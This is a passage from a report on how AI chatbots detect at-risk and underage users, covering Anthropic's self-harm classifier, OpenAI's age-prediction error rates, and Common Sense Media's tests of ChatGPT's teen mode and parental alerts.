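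Anthropic's description of its suicide and self-harm classifier on Claude.ai says that it flags fictional scenarios about these subjects as well as users in danger, and a protocol Anthropic published also includes users who want to help someone else. The classifier is therefore closer to detecting situations where support might help than to detecting user vulnerability. This broad coverage is reasonable when the result is a banner, but it would make the classifier a poor basis for refusal. Neither document gives its error rate. In December 2025, Anthropic was also developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user might be under 18.

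The evidence on errors is better for age prediction, though still thin. OpenAI's system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that The Decoder summarised. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that rate would leave about 12 million of them with adult settings. Adults are also misclassified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teen category who objected to giving more personal details to get out of it, but such complaints don't show how often this error occurs.

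Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would detect teenagers using accounts registered to adults. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen settings. The testers then said repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT mentioned that age in a reply, but the accounts stayed in the adult category.

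The chat model could evidently use the stated age in its reply, but the system that controlled the safeguards did not act on it. An internal representation of the user would not have been enough to protect these accounts. The test can't give an overall error rate because testers may differ from real teenagers in the other signals the system uses, such as the times they are active.

The institute also tested alerts meant to tell parents when a teenager may be in serious danger. On more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, sometimes for up to an hour, and no alert arrived. Testers did receive four alerts on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, so the institute suggested that alerts depend more on a user's history than on the severity of a message. If so, the design might reduce false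 alarms, but it would miss a teenager who discloses a crisis for the first time.

OpenAI disputes the findings, saying in ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) that most of the testing may have ended before the parental controls were fully active. Fowler acknowledges that activation can take several hours on newly linked accounts but says failures also occurred well after that. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates.

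Placing a user in the right category did not reliably improve the replies either. The institute ran the same prompts on teenagers' accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. After the launch, ChatGPT more often encouraged users to talk to a trusted adult. But the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for a crisis resource.
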